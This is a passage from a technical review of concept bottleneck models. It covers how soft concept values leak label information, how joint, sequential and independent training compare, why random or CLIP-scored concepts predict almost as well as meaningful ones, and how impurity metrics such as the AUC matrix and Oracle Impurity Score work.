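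Training can arrive at such a code in small steps. Random initial weights will usually make the label predictor slightly favour one label, say "cat", when "fur" is high. The label loss then falls if the concept predictor raises "fur" for cats and lowers it for dogs. This makes "fur" a better clue to the label, so training increases the weight on it, which in turn strengthens the label loss's effect on the concept predictor. Another run could just as easily end with "fur" higher for dogs.

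In the table, "fur" alone would tell the animals apart, but the second concept makes the code more robust. If a blurred photograph lowers both of a cat's values by 0.1, "fur" becomes 0.8, the value for a clear photograph of a dog, but the difference between the cat's two values is still +0.1. A code spread over several concepts is also hard for a person to spot, and correcting only one of the values can corrupt it.

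Training favors leakage because it can reduce the label loss that remains when the label predictor uses only the concepts. In this example, that loss is the full 0.693, because the concepts do not help distinguish cats from dogs.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence that joint training does this on real data. They trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time, so each label predictor received a single number. For the tenth concept, a predictor given the radiologist's true rating had a root mean square error of 0.80 on the arthritis grade. The error was 0.75 with sequential training and 0.44 with joint training, almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. Nearly all the extra information for this concept therefore came from joint training. For the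 first concept, the errors were 0.62 with the true rating, 0.56 with sequential training and 0.49 with joint training, so about half of the improvement appeared without any influence from the label loss.

### Doubt about the concept and leakage about the label

A soft value should vary with the confidence that the evidence for its concept justifies. If a crow's wings are in shadow, 0.6 is better justified than 1 as a value for "black wings". But the same number also reflects position relative to the decision surface, so the two are hard to separate.

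Havasi and colleagues' hard models use confidence without giving that number to the label predictor, because they average label predictions over binary draws of the concepts. With a single concept of probability p, the average is

ŷ = p f(1) + (1 − p) f(0).

The label predictor f receives only 0 or 1, and p only sets the weight given to each of its two outputs. The cat and dog code doesn't work here because f was trained on true concepts, which were always (1, 1). A cat would produce the draw "fur but no tail" 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and a dog 8% of the time, but f has had no chance to learn to associate that draw with cats.

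Lockhart and colleagues also want to preserve the use of uncertainty about a concept as evidence about the label. They constructed a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for examples with label 0 and easy for examples with label 1. The concept's true value carries no information about the label, but uncertainty about it strongly indicates label 0. Averaging over binary draws cannot use this uncertainty, because f(0) and f(1) are both ½, and so is every weighted average of them.

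Their solution uses Monte Carlo dropout. They run the concept predictor many times with different units switched off at random, threshold each result to 0 or 1, and average the results. The label predictor learns from this average, which shows how often the network changes its answer. The table compares this method with ordinary hard and soft concepts on three of their datasets.

| Dataset | Hard | Hard with dropout | Soft |
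|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is clear and uninformative | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% |
| Concept is undeterminable for label 0 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| Concept is slightly ambiguous for one label | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.5% |

The first two rows support the method, since it gains nothing where only leakage could help and recovers most of the accuracy where uncertainty is informative. The third row is harder to interpret because the 40-point gap between dropout and soft concepts could be leakage or genuine uncertainty that dropout is too coarse to detect. The ambiguous examples in that dataset are the ones near the decision surface, so the leaked distance from that surface is almost the same quantity as the legitimate uncertainty.

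Definitions based on mutual information don't resolve the problem. In the second dataset, the true concept C carries no information about the label, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) counts everything the label predictor learns from the concept predictor's doubt as leakage. The result also depends on what the soft concepts are compared with. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes leakage as label information in the soft concepts that is missing from the hard ones. In the earlier example of a concept identical to the label, the probabilities gave 0.28 bits about the label and their thresholded versions gave 0.19, so the leakage is 0.09 bits if "hard" means the thresholded predictions and zero if it means the true concepts.

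A well-calibrated concept probability can still leak other information. Suppose one species of black-winged bird lives in dense forest and another on open beaches. Photographs of the forest species are darker, so its "black wings" values cluster around 0.6, while the beach species gets values around 0.9. Each value may be the confidence that the photograph justifies, but a label predictor can still use it to tell the species apart. Inspecting the "black wings" values alone could not show whether the model uses 0.6 as a measure of doubt about the wings or as a sign of forest.

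With annotations for the other concepts and the label, one can look for patterns in the predicted values. In their experiment with two concepts, Parisini and colleagues attributed a cluster of values near 0.5 to examples the model was unsure about, and treated it as leakage when the remaining values varied with the second concept or the label. This test would flag the forest birds even if the label predictor ignored the difference.

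Another approach is to report uncertainty separately from the concept probability. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a text model that predicts each concept with five output heads. The variance between the heads measures the model's uncertainty, and a separate output estimates how ambiguous the text is. A reader can then distinguish an ambiguous sentence from a poorly learned concept, which isn't possible with a single probability of 0.5. But both numbers are computed from the input, so either could carry other information, just as a probability can.

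## Random and generated concepts that predict as well as meaningful ones

A model can predict the label well from meaningless concepts, because an input's distance to a decision surface carries information even when the surface matches nothing a person would recognise. High label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept set is meaningful. The problem is most serious in recent models whose concepts come from a language model, because they usually have no human annotations to check the concept values against.

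### Concepts drawn at random

Mahinpei and colleagues tested meaningless concepts on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, where the task was to predict whether the digit is even. To create a concept, they drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel and added up the weighted pixel values of each image. They picked a random cut-off within the range of these sums and counted the concept as present in images whose sum fell below it. They trained a soft CBM sequentially on these concepts and, for comparison, a label predictor on their binary values. The table gives average label accuracy over ten runs.

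| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft versions did better at every size, and their advantage grew from 3 to 14 percentage points. A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%, so 100 meaningless concepts recovered most of the accuracy available from the image.

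The hard versions also scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, which Mahinpei and colleagues took as a sign that even binary concepts can encode more than intended. The way they drew the concepts probably explains part of this. Because all the weights are positive, each sum mostly measures how much ink the digit contains. Any two of the random directions have a cosine of about 0.75, so they are far from independent in the everyday sense. Applying many cut-offs to nearly the same quantity sorts the images by amount of ink, and a one or a seven usually has less ink than a zero or a six.

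### Scoring generated concepts with CLIP

Annotating concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer CBMs use a list of concepts generated by a language model and score them with a vision-language model. CLIP, the usual choice, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder outputs a vector, called an embedding, and training on captioned images makes the embeddings of a matching image and text point in similar directions.

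Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, asked GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class in a photograph. If V is the embedding of an image and Tᵢ the embedding of the i-th concept, the concept's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

sᵢ = V·Tᵢ / (‖V‖ ‖Tᵢ‖).

A linear label predictor then learns from the scores. The scores are soft concepts, but the procedure never checks whether "hooked beak" scores high only when the beak is hooked.

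An embedding's scores on d independent words determine its d coordinates, just as the logits of a linear concept predictor can. In an example with d = 2 that ignores the scaling to unit length, the word "river" has the direction (2, 1) and "monument" has the direction (1, 1). An image of a cat with the embedding (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1 = 7 for "river" and 3 + 1 = 4 for "monument". These scores give back both coordinates of the embedding, since 7 − 4 = 3 and 2×4 − 7 = 1. If a good cat classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, a label predictor can get the same result by giving the "river" score a weight of 2 and the "monument" score a weight of −3 (2×7 − 3×4 = 2).

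The same holds in any dimension. Write z for the embedding and T for the matrix whose k rows are the concept directions, so that the scores are s = Tz. If d of the rows are independent, then for every weight vector w there is a w̃ with w = Tᵀw̃, and therefore

w·z = w̃·s.

If the d concept directions are linearly independent, every linear classifier on the embedding has an exact equivalent on the scores. The proof doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, so it also covers d directions drawn at random from a continuous distribution, which are linearly independent with probability 1.

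Some models train their own linear concept layer to imitate the scores of a vision-language model. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear layers in a row, W_c for the concepts and W_f for the label, multiply into a single one:

W_f W_c z = W z.

They call this the linearity problem. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, such a model reached more than 85% accuracy with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as its concepts, and also with terms from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. It reached 88% with relevant concepts, while a linear classifier on the image embedding reached 91.3%. The model collapses completely into one layer only if there are enough concepts, and here there were 2,500 random strings for an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

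### How many random words are enough

Yan and colleagues compared attributes generated by GPT-3 with random words on the CUB birds, using a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional embeddings. Each random concept consisted of one to five words from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random words classified the 200 species as accurately as the GPT-3 attributes. Their accuracy fell only slightly with 256 concepts, but sharply with 64.

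Yan and colleagues argue that random words predict well because their embeddings are nearly orthogonal, so projecting an image onto 512 of them preserves its information. Linear independence would be enough in principle, but near-orthogonality makes the information easier to use. When two directions almost coincide, their scores are almost equal, and the label predictor has to amplify a tiny difference between them. Yan and colleagues also tried concepts made of random colours and the word "wings", whose embeddings lie close together. These did worse than random words when there were many concepts and better when there were few, so meaning helps when the number of concepts is small.

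Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, derived how the loss depends on the number of concepts. Suppose a linear classifier on the embedding computes w·z + b, and a second linear classifier has to imitate it from k concept directions drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The expected squared error of the best imitation satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d.

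Here λ_max is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. The factor 1 − k/d is the average fraction of the squared length of w that is lost because the second classifier can only use combinations of the k random directions. For d = 512, the bound falls to 87.5% of its starting value with 64 concepts, to 50% with 256 and to zero with 512. The bound applies to the error in a class's score, but predictions change only when the order of the top classes changes, so accuracy can fall less than the bound suggests, as it did with 256 random words.

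These results complicate comparisons with human annotations. Yan and colleagues got 47.4% accuracy on the birds with 312 binary attributes marked by people and 52.6% with CLIP scores for human-designed attributes. They concluded that the human annotations are noisier. That may be right, but 312 soft scores would also pass on much of the image embedding even if CLIP judged the attributes poorly.

### Limiting the concepts used for each class

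Random concepts fail when there are few of them, so restricting how many the label predictor may use can expose them. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the number of non-zero weights in a linear label predictor divided by the number of classes. At an NEC of 5, a class depends on five concepts on average, few enough for a person to read. They reach a target NEC by penalising large weights during training and then deleting the smallest ones.

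Their own model, VLG-CBM, takes candidate concepts from a language model and uses an object detector to find them in the training images. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. The table compares VLG-CBM at NEC = 5 with an untrained random concept layer and with LaBo and LF-CBM, two earlier models that use generated concepts and CLIP. All four use the same CLIP image encoder. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

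| Dataset | Random layer | LaBo | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 44.8% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | 18.0% | 24.3% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB | 25.4% | 42.0% | 31.4% | 60.4% |

The limit clearly separates trained concepts from random ones, but the random layer still reached 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would reach 10%. Its lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that leakage is under control, as Srivastava and colleagues say it does. One reason the random layer does so well is that the limit applies to each class separately. The random layer for CUB had 512 units, and 200 species with five weights each can together use all of them. Training also selects the five units that happen to suit each species best.

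The result also depends on the image encoder. With ResNet-18 in place of CLIP, the random layer reached 68.9% on CUB at NEC = 5, well above LF-CBM's 53.5% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.8%. This is probably because ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise the bird species, so even a few random directions in its embedding separated them well.

A low NEC more clearly benefits explanations. Many interfaces show only the concepts with the largest weights, so Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the top five weights per class from models trained on CUB. This changed 49% of predictions for LF-CBM and 81% for LaBo, which had no limit on NEC, so a list of five concepts would have misrepresented many of their decisions. It changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, as expected for a model already restricted to about five concepts.

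VLG-CBM's concept annotations may themselves carry label information. The detector searches each training image only for the concepts that the language model proposed for that image's class. If it proposed "black wings" for crows but not for blackbirds, every photograph of a blackbird is labeled as lacking black wings, and the concept predictor learns to tell the two birds apart. A small NEC cannot prevent this. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tested for leakage directly and found that VLG-CBM was the only model of its kind to largely avoid it on Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images, but had 92% leakage on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

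### Dividing the concepts among the branches of a tree

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) limits which concepts can affect each decision by arranging the classes in a tree, built by clustering their average CLIP embeddings. For CIFAR-10, the first node separates animals from vehicles, and later nodes separate smaller groups until one class remains. Each node has its own concepts and its own linear layer, which turns their scores into a probability for each branch. The probability of "cat" is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it, multiplied by a learned correction. Concepts such as "side doors" belong to the vehicle branch, so they cannot help distinguish a cat from a dog.

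The paper's Proposition 4.1 gives the number of random concepts each design needs, assuming that a linear classifier can separate the classes in the d-dimensional embedding and that the concept directions are independent and uniformly random. A flat bottleneck then preserves the separation with high probability once it has on the order of d concepts. A tree with m branching nodes needs on the order of md concepts in total, because each node needs its own set of order d.

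Wang and Paschke argue for the proposition informally but don't prove it, and its second half seems too strong. Animals and vehicles may lie so far apart in the embedding that a few random directions separate them. The paper's own tests suggest that the number of concepts often doesn't need to be of order d. When d was 512, a flat model reached almost 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 64 random concepts.

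The factor m did appear in these tests, which used random dictionary phrases and a tree with four branching nodes.

| Total random concepts | Flat model | Tree with four nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

With 64 phrases, about 16 per node, the tree reached 76.0% accuracy, close to the 76.9% of a flat model with 16 phrases in a separate set of runs. Leakage can still occur within a node, and the tree's advantage shrinks as the total number of phrases grows. Strengthening the sparsity penalty on a flat model also lowered its accuracy with random phrases, from 84.5% to 38.8% over the range tested.

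With concepts generated for the task, the tree lost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.6%, against 90.9% for LaBo with the same budget of 60 concepts, and its NEC was 7 instead of 58. Wang and Paschke measure the contribution of meaning as the relative gain over random phrases:

(accuracy with generated concepts − accuracy with random phrases) / accuracy with random phrases.

This was 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo. On ImageNet with 1,000 concepts, LaBo reached 72.9%, a flat model with random phrases reached 72.8%, and a linear classifier on the embedding reached 73.0%. Using meaningful concepts instead of random phrases therefore added almost nothing to the flat model. The tree reached 72.9% with generated concepts and 69.6% with random phrases.

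Part of the gain over random phrases comes from selection rather than meaning, because Wang and Paschke also use the training labels to choose the most predictive concepts for each node. In another experiment, they picked concepts at random from the generated list. The tree then reached 81.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.5% for random phrases and 92.3% for selected concepts. The runs are not perfectly matched, but selection seems to account for about two thirds of the improvement. On CUB the corresponding figures were 57.5%, 47.1% and 65.8%, so more than half of the improvement there seems to come from using generated concepts instead of random phrases.

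Some of the selected concepts also do not fit the images. The tree correctly classified an image of a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, but the most active concepts on its path included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" in the class name led to the second.

### A non-linear concept predictor and an entropy test

Tapli and colleagues try to stop the two linear layers from merging by placing a non-linear function between them. Their concept predictor is a small two-layer network trained to reproduce the concept scores of a vision-language model. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered this model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points but made almost no difference to the linear version.

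The change makes the model sensitive to its concept set, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions depend on the concepts, as the paper claims it does. The non-linear model reached about 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts, so after the 25-point drop it was still right roughly 60% of the time with random strings, on a task with 100 classes. Mahinpei and colleagues also used a non-linear concept predictor, and its soft outputs for random concepts still predicted parity with 92% accuracy. Some of the 25-point drop may also have occurred because the scores of random strings are hard to learn, since the results with them varied widely between runs.

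On its own, the non-linear function reduced accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered about three points by distillation, in which the label predictor also learns to imitate a linear classifier trained directly on the image embedding. That classifier never uses the concepts, so imitating it trains the label predictor to extract whatever information about the embedding remains in the scores. They say that their distilled models need further tests for leakage.

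It also proposes a way to judge a concept set before training. For each image, the method takes the 100 highest concept scores, after standardising them, converts them into a probability distribution and computes its entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and highest, at ln 100 ≈ 4.61, when all are equal. The idea is that relevant concepts should respond more selectively and so give lower entropy.

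With a vision-language model called SAIL, the average entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, it was 4.479 for relevant concepts and 4.480 for Roman law. On CUB, the entropy with CLIP was lower for Roman law (4.42) than for the birds' own attributes (4.46), although Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as clear for all models and datasets. The test is therefore least informative with CLIP, the model that most of these bottlenecks use.

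## Joint, sequential and independent training compared

The results with random words came from label predictors trained on fixed concept scores, which is sequential training. They show that concept values can carry a lot of extra information even when the label loss never adjusts the concept predictor. Joint training also rewards the concept predictor for encoding the label. Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning to use such an encoding.

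### Where label information enters

In joint training, both losses adjust the concept predictor. Take a single concept with true value c, logit z and probability σ(z). The label y is binary, and the label predictor multiplies z by a weight w to compute the probability p that y = 1. With the usual cross-entropy losses, the derivative of the joint loss with respect to z is

λ(σ(z) − c) + w(p − y).

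The term with λ pulls the probability towards the true concept value, and the other term moves z in whichever direction improves the label prediction. Suppose the concept is present, w = 2, and the label predictor gives p = 0.05 for an example with label 0. The two terms cancel when

σ(z) = 1 − wp/λ = 1 − 0.1/λ,

which is 0.90 at λ = 1. If the concept is present and the label is 1, both terms push σ(z) towards 1. The concept is equally present in both examples, but its value ends up lower for label 0. A real network can't set every logit freely, but training pushes it in this direction.

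Sequential training removes the second term, so the concept predictor learns only from the concept annotations. But the label predictor still learns from the concept predictor's outputs and can use any variation in them that correlates with the label, as in the parity experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues.

Independent and sequential training fit the concept predictor in the same way. With the same data and random seed, the two models therefore produce identical concept values, and any measure of the information in those values gives both the same leakage. They differ in the label predictor, which in independent training is trained only on true concepts.

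| Regime | Label loss adjusts the concept predictor | Label predictor learns from | Label predictor can learn a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | Predicted concepts | Yes |
| Sequential | No | Predicted concepts | Yes |
| Independent | No | True concepts | No |

The independent label predictor is at a disadvantage at test time because it receives probabilities instead of the true values it learned from, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes. For example, a label predictor might add up ten attributes with equal weights. If a bird has all ten but sits in shadow, each might get a probability of 0.6. The sum is then 6, the same as for a clearly visible bird that has only six of them. A sequentially trained label predictor can adapt to such outputs, for instance by giving less weight to attributes that the concept predictor often gets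 wrong. This adaptation is legitimate, but it depends on access to soft outputs, which also lets the label predictor use leaked information.

### Predicting arthritis from one concept

The table gives the full results of the single-concept test by Margeloiu and colleagues, as root mean square errors on the arthritis grade. Comparing each regime with a "concept oracle", the independent model's label predictor applied to the radiologist's true rating, shows how much that regime gains from extra information.

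| Model | Single concepts, range | Single concepts, average | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The joint models had a much lower error than the oracle for every concept, so their single unit must have carried information about the grade that the true rating lacks. Their error also varied little with the choice of concept, although some ratings are far more informative than others. Koh and colleagues reported an error of 0.44 for an ordinary network on this task, so one unit carried nearly all the information about the grade that such a network can extract from the image. One continuous unit can do this because the grade is itself a single number.

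The sequential models did at least as well as the oracle for all ten concepts, and better by up to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly, but the standard deviations are below 0.01, so random initialisation is unlikely to explain the difference. On average, sequential training achieved about a fifth of the joint models' improvement over the oracle. The rest required the label loss to adjust the concept predictor.

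Even the independent models had lower error than the oracle for six of the ten concepts, by up to 0.05. They use the same label predictor as the oracle, so the improvement must come from the predicted values. Ratings have only a few levels, while predictions can fall between them. If a knee with a rating of 1 looks badly arthritic overall, the concept predictor might output 1.4. A label predictor trained on true ratings has learned that higher ratings go with higher grades, so it correctly raises its estimate of the grade. Independent training therefore prevents the label predictor from learning a code, but leaked information can still help when it shifts a concept prediction in the same direction as the grade.

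The test probably exaggerates the leakage in a full joint model. With one concept, the label loss acts on a single unit, and nine of the ten concept losses that would normally counter it are missing. Margeloiu and colleagues also don't report how well that unit still predicted its concept.

The oracle's error drops to 0.16 when it has all ten true ratings, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. The models stay at 0.42 to 0.44 because they must first predict the ratings from the image, with a typical error of about 0.53 per concept in the experiments by Koh and colleagues. The ordinary network does no better than the CBMs, so the main limit on accuracy seems to be what such a network can learn from the X-rays. If so, extra information in the concept values can add little accuracy, and the equal errors of the joint and sequential models don't show that they leak equally.

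### Which concepts the label predictors rely on

On the CUB bird dataset, Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether the label predictors give each concept the same importance as the oracle does. They used Integrated Gradients, which moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each input's effect on the output. For a linear label predictor, a concept's importance is its weight times the change in its value from the baseline.

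Margeloiu and colleagues compared the importance scores using R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. R² was 0.47 between the sequential model and the oracle, 0.24 between the joint model and the oracle, and only 0.07 between the sequential and joint models. They concluded that the models use predicted concepts as proxies for label information.

The lower agreement for joint training is consistent with leakage, but R² can also be low without it. Many bird attributes overlap, so different weights can give the same predictions. If the models passed on logits, as those of Koh and colleagues did, their label predictors also received inputs on a different scale from the oracle's zeros and ones. A useful baseline would be the agreement between two oracles with different random seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga later ran a similar check with 22 bird attributes and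 found that two independent models shared on average 4.45 of their five most heavily weighted concepts per species. Random seeds alone may therefore cause little disagreement, although top-five overlap is a different measure from R² and the concept set was much smaller.

The R² comparison omits the independent model, but its score would be of little use for measuring leakage. The independent model has the same label predictor as the oracle, so when the label predictors are linear, their weights are identical regardless of what information the concept values contain.

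### Why joint training was attractive

The original results of Koh and colleagues gave people a good reason to choose joint training, at least for birds.

| Model | X-ray grade, RMSE | X-ray concepts, RMSE | Bird species, error | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
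| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On birds, joint training closed about two thirds of the gap between the other CBMs and the ordinary network. It also predicted the concepts slightly better, with about 3.5 wrong attributes per photograph instead of 3.8. On X-rays, it matched sequential training on the grade and was slightly worse on the concepts.

Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest label accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy. This can favour leakage, since extra information encoded in the soft concept predictions can raise label accuracy without changing which concepts the model gets right.

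Some of the gain on birds may be legitimate, because with class-level concepts, learning to recognise the species also helps the model predict attributes. But another experiment in the same paper suggests that the advantage was fragile. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background during training and switched the backgrounds at test time. The joint and independent models both had an error of 48.2%, compared with 49.6% for the sequential model and 62.7% for the ordinary network. The joint model may have lost its advantage over the independent one because its concept values had carried cues from the background, but the experiment did not measure leakage, so there could be other explanations.

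Sequential training did no better than independent training on birds, although it fits the label predictor to predicted concepts. Contrary to what Zhang and colleagues say, this only partly removes the mismatch between training and test inputs. A concept predictor is usually more accurate on the photographs it was trained on, so the label predictor may learn from values close to the true concepts and then receive worse ones at test time. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on CUB is much lower on test images than on training images.

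Joint training was less attractive when people corrected concepts. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped the independent model most on both X-rays and birds. On X-rays, its error was slightly higher than that of the other two models before any correction and the lowest once all ten concepts were replaced. Margeloiu and colleagues describe these results correctly in their text, but in a figure caption they write that joint and sequential models respond best to corrections.

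Koh and colleagues explain that the independent label predictor was trained on true concepts, which are what corrections supply. They suspect that their way of setting corrected logits for birds also disadvantaged the joint and sequential models. Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar pattern in 2026 with the full set of 112 attributes. Leaky models, including a joint one that passes on logits, improved with corrections, but several improved less than the independent model.

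### The effect of the concept loss weight

The earlier formula, σ(z) = 1 − 0.1/λ, shows why increasing λ reduces leakage but does not necessarily remove it. At λ = 0.2, the value for a concept that is present falls to 0.5, so the model can no longer identify the concept reliably. The value is 0.90 at λ = 1 and 0.99 at λ = 10. Both predictions are correct, but the value can still differ from that of an example with the other label.

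A higher λ reduced leakage less in the logit models of Parisini and colleagues, perhaps because logits don't squeeze such small differences together. They also found that leakage levels off above zero as λ increases. This is expected because joint training then approaches sequential training, in which concept values still carry extra information. Very high values of λ can cause other problems. On a variant of the majority dataset, only three of five training runs at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50 exceeded 90% label accuracy. On a set of synthetic images, leakage rose again at high λ. Parisini and colleagues attribute both effects to concept supervision so strong that the model learns the label poorly.

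A single λ also treats all concepts alike, although they may not leak equally. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, in jointly trained models, poorly detected concepts had more concept-task leakage than the others. Concepts that leaked more about the label also tended to leak more about other concepts. These are correlations, so they don't establish whether label leakage makes a concept's predictions less accurate or whether difficulty in detecting a concept causes more label leakage.

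### Whether sequential training is enough

Recent papers disagree about whether sequential training reduces leakage. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does, because the concept predictor learns without the label, but they did not measure leakage. Parisini and colleagues wrote the same year that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, citing 2021 experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues. In their own experiments, Parisini and colleagues compared joint soft models with independent hard ones, so they did not test this claim directly.

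The amount of leakage in sequential models seems to depend heavily on the number of concepts. With a single X-ray concept, sequential training lowered the average error by 0.05 compared with the oracle, while joint training lowered it by 0.22. But Mahinpei and colleagues' sequential models predicted parity with 92% accuracy from 100 random concepts, so given enough concepts, leakage can be high even when the concept predictor isn't trained on the label.

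Parisini and colleagues classify models that use generated concepts and train a label predictor on fixed CLIP scores as sequential CBMs, so the success of random words is also evidence that sequential training isn't enough to prevent leakage. They add that predicting a probability distribution over concepts isn't enough either, unless the model thresholds the sampled concepts before passing them to the label predictor.

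Independent training offers more protection. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that it may be the only regime in which the concepts are interpretable, predict the label and respond properly to corrections. Makonnen and colleagues describe this as a recommendation to combine independent training with hard concepts, but the 2021 paper recommends independent training alone. The difference matters because an independently trained model with soft concepts can still benefit from leaked information by accident, as the X-ray results suggest.

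Researchers still use independent training when they want to limit leakage or keep the two parts separate. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of noisy annotations, uses it for its main experiments, and Espinosa Zarlenga uses it as a baseline with minimal leakage. Makonnen and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the lack of communication between the two parts during training.

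The loss of accuracy can be large when there are few concepts. With 22 bird attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent model reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 extra units alongside the concepts reached 73.3%. He attributes the difference to the incomplete concept set. However, Parisini and colleagues gave a classifier the true values of 22 bird attributes, and it reached 84%. Their classifier was more flexible than his linear one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the loss comes from errors in predicting the concepts rather than from missing concepts. A small concept set also has less redundancy to compensate for such errors.

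The model that reached 73.3% was trained with an additional penalty, which Espinosa Zarlenga proposes as a compromise between the regimes. The penalty is the label loss computed with true concept values instead of predicted ones. In an ordinary CBM with one value per concept, this is the same loss that trains an independent label predictor, L_Y(f(c), y). He therefore describes independent training as the limit in which the penalty's weight becomes infinite. That is correct for the label predictor, but the penalty in such a CBM doesn't depend on the concept predictor. If the rest of the joint loss stays in place, the label loss on predicted concepts still adjusts the concept predictor, which can learn to shift its values in directions that the label predictor already associates with the correct label.

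## Detecting impurity and leakage with prediction and input tests

Neither concept accuracy nor label accuracy shows whether a model leaks, so researchers use other tests. Some train a second model on the concept values and measure what it can predict from them. Others examine which parts of an image affect each concept prediction.

### The AUC matrix

The simplest prediction test measures how well each unit predicts each concept. With k concepts, the results form a k × k matrix of AUCs, with each unit's score for its own concept on the diagonal. Mahinpei and colleagues used this test on their majority-of-three models, with 0.5 as the baseline for the off-diagonal entries.

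When the true concepts are correlated, an AUC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline. Suppose half of all birds have black wings, half have black tails, and the two attributes agree in 80% of birds. Take one bird with a black tail and one without. The probability that only the black-tailed bird has black wings is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that both or neither do is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Ties count half, so the true value of "black wings" predicts black tails with an AUC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. A learned "black wings" unit that also scores 0.80 is therefore not impure.

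Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, solve this by computing a second matrix, the oracle matrix, from the true concepts and comparing the two. They also train a small helper network for each entry instead of ranking examples by the unit's raw value. The helper network can reverse the scale, so the unit's direction no longer matters, and it can learn that a concept goes with middling values.

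### The Oracle Impurity Score

Write M̂ for the matrix from the learned values and M for the oracle matrix. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) is

OIS = (2/k) √( Σᵢⱼ (M̂ᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² ),

which is twice the root mean square difference between the matrices. No entry should differ by more than 0.5, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The table continues the example with invented scores for two learned units.

| Unit | Wings, oracle | Tail, oracle | Wings, learned | Tail, learned |
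|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Black tail | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The differences are −0.02, 0.15, 0.02 and −0.01, so

OIS = (2/2) √(0.0004 + 0.0225 + 0.0004 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.15.

Nearly all of this comes from the wing unit, which predicts black tails much better than the true wing colour does.

Because the OIS squares each difference, it can't distinguish too much information about another concept from too little. If the wing unit scored 0.65 for black tails instead of 0.95, the OIS would be the same, although the unit would hold too little information about tails. An inaccurate concept predictor also raises the score through the diagonal entries. Because the OIS is an average, it can stay low even when one unit is very impure. If one of 112 independent concepts had a unit that revealed all the others perfectly, and the other units were pure, the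 OIS would be only 0.09.

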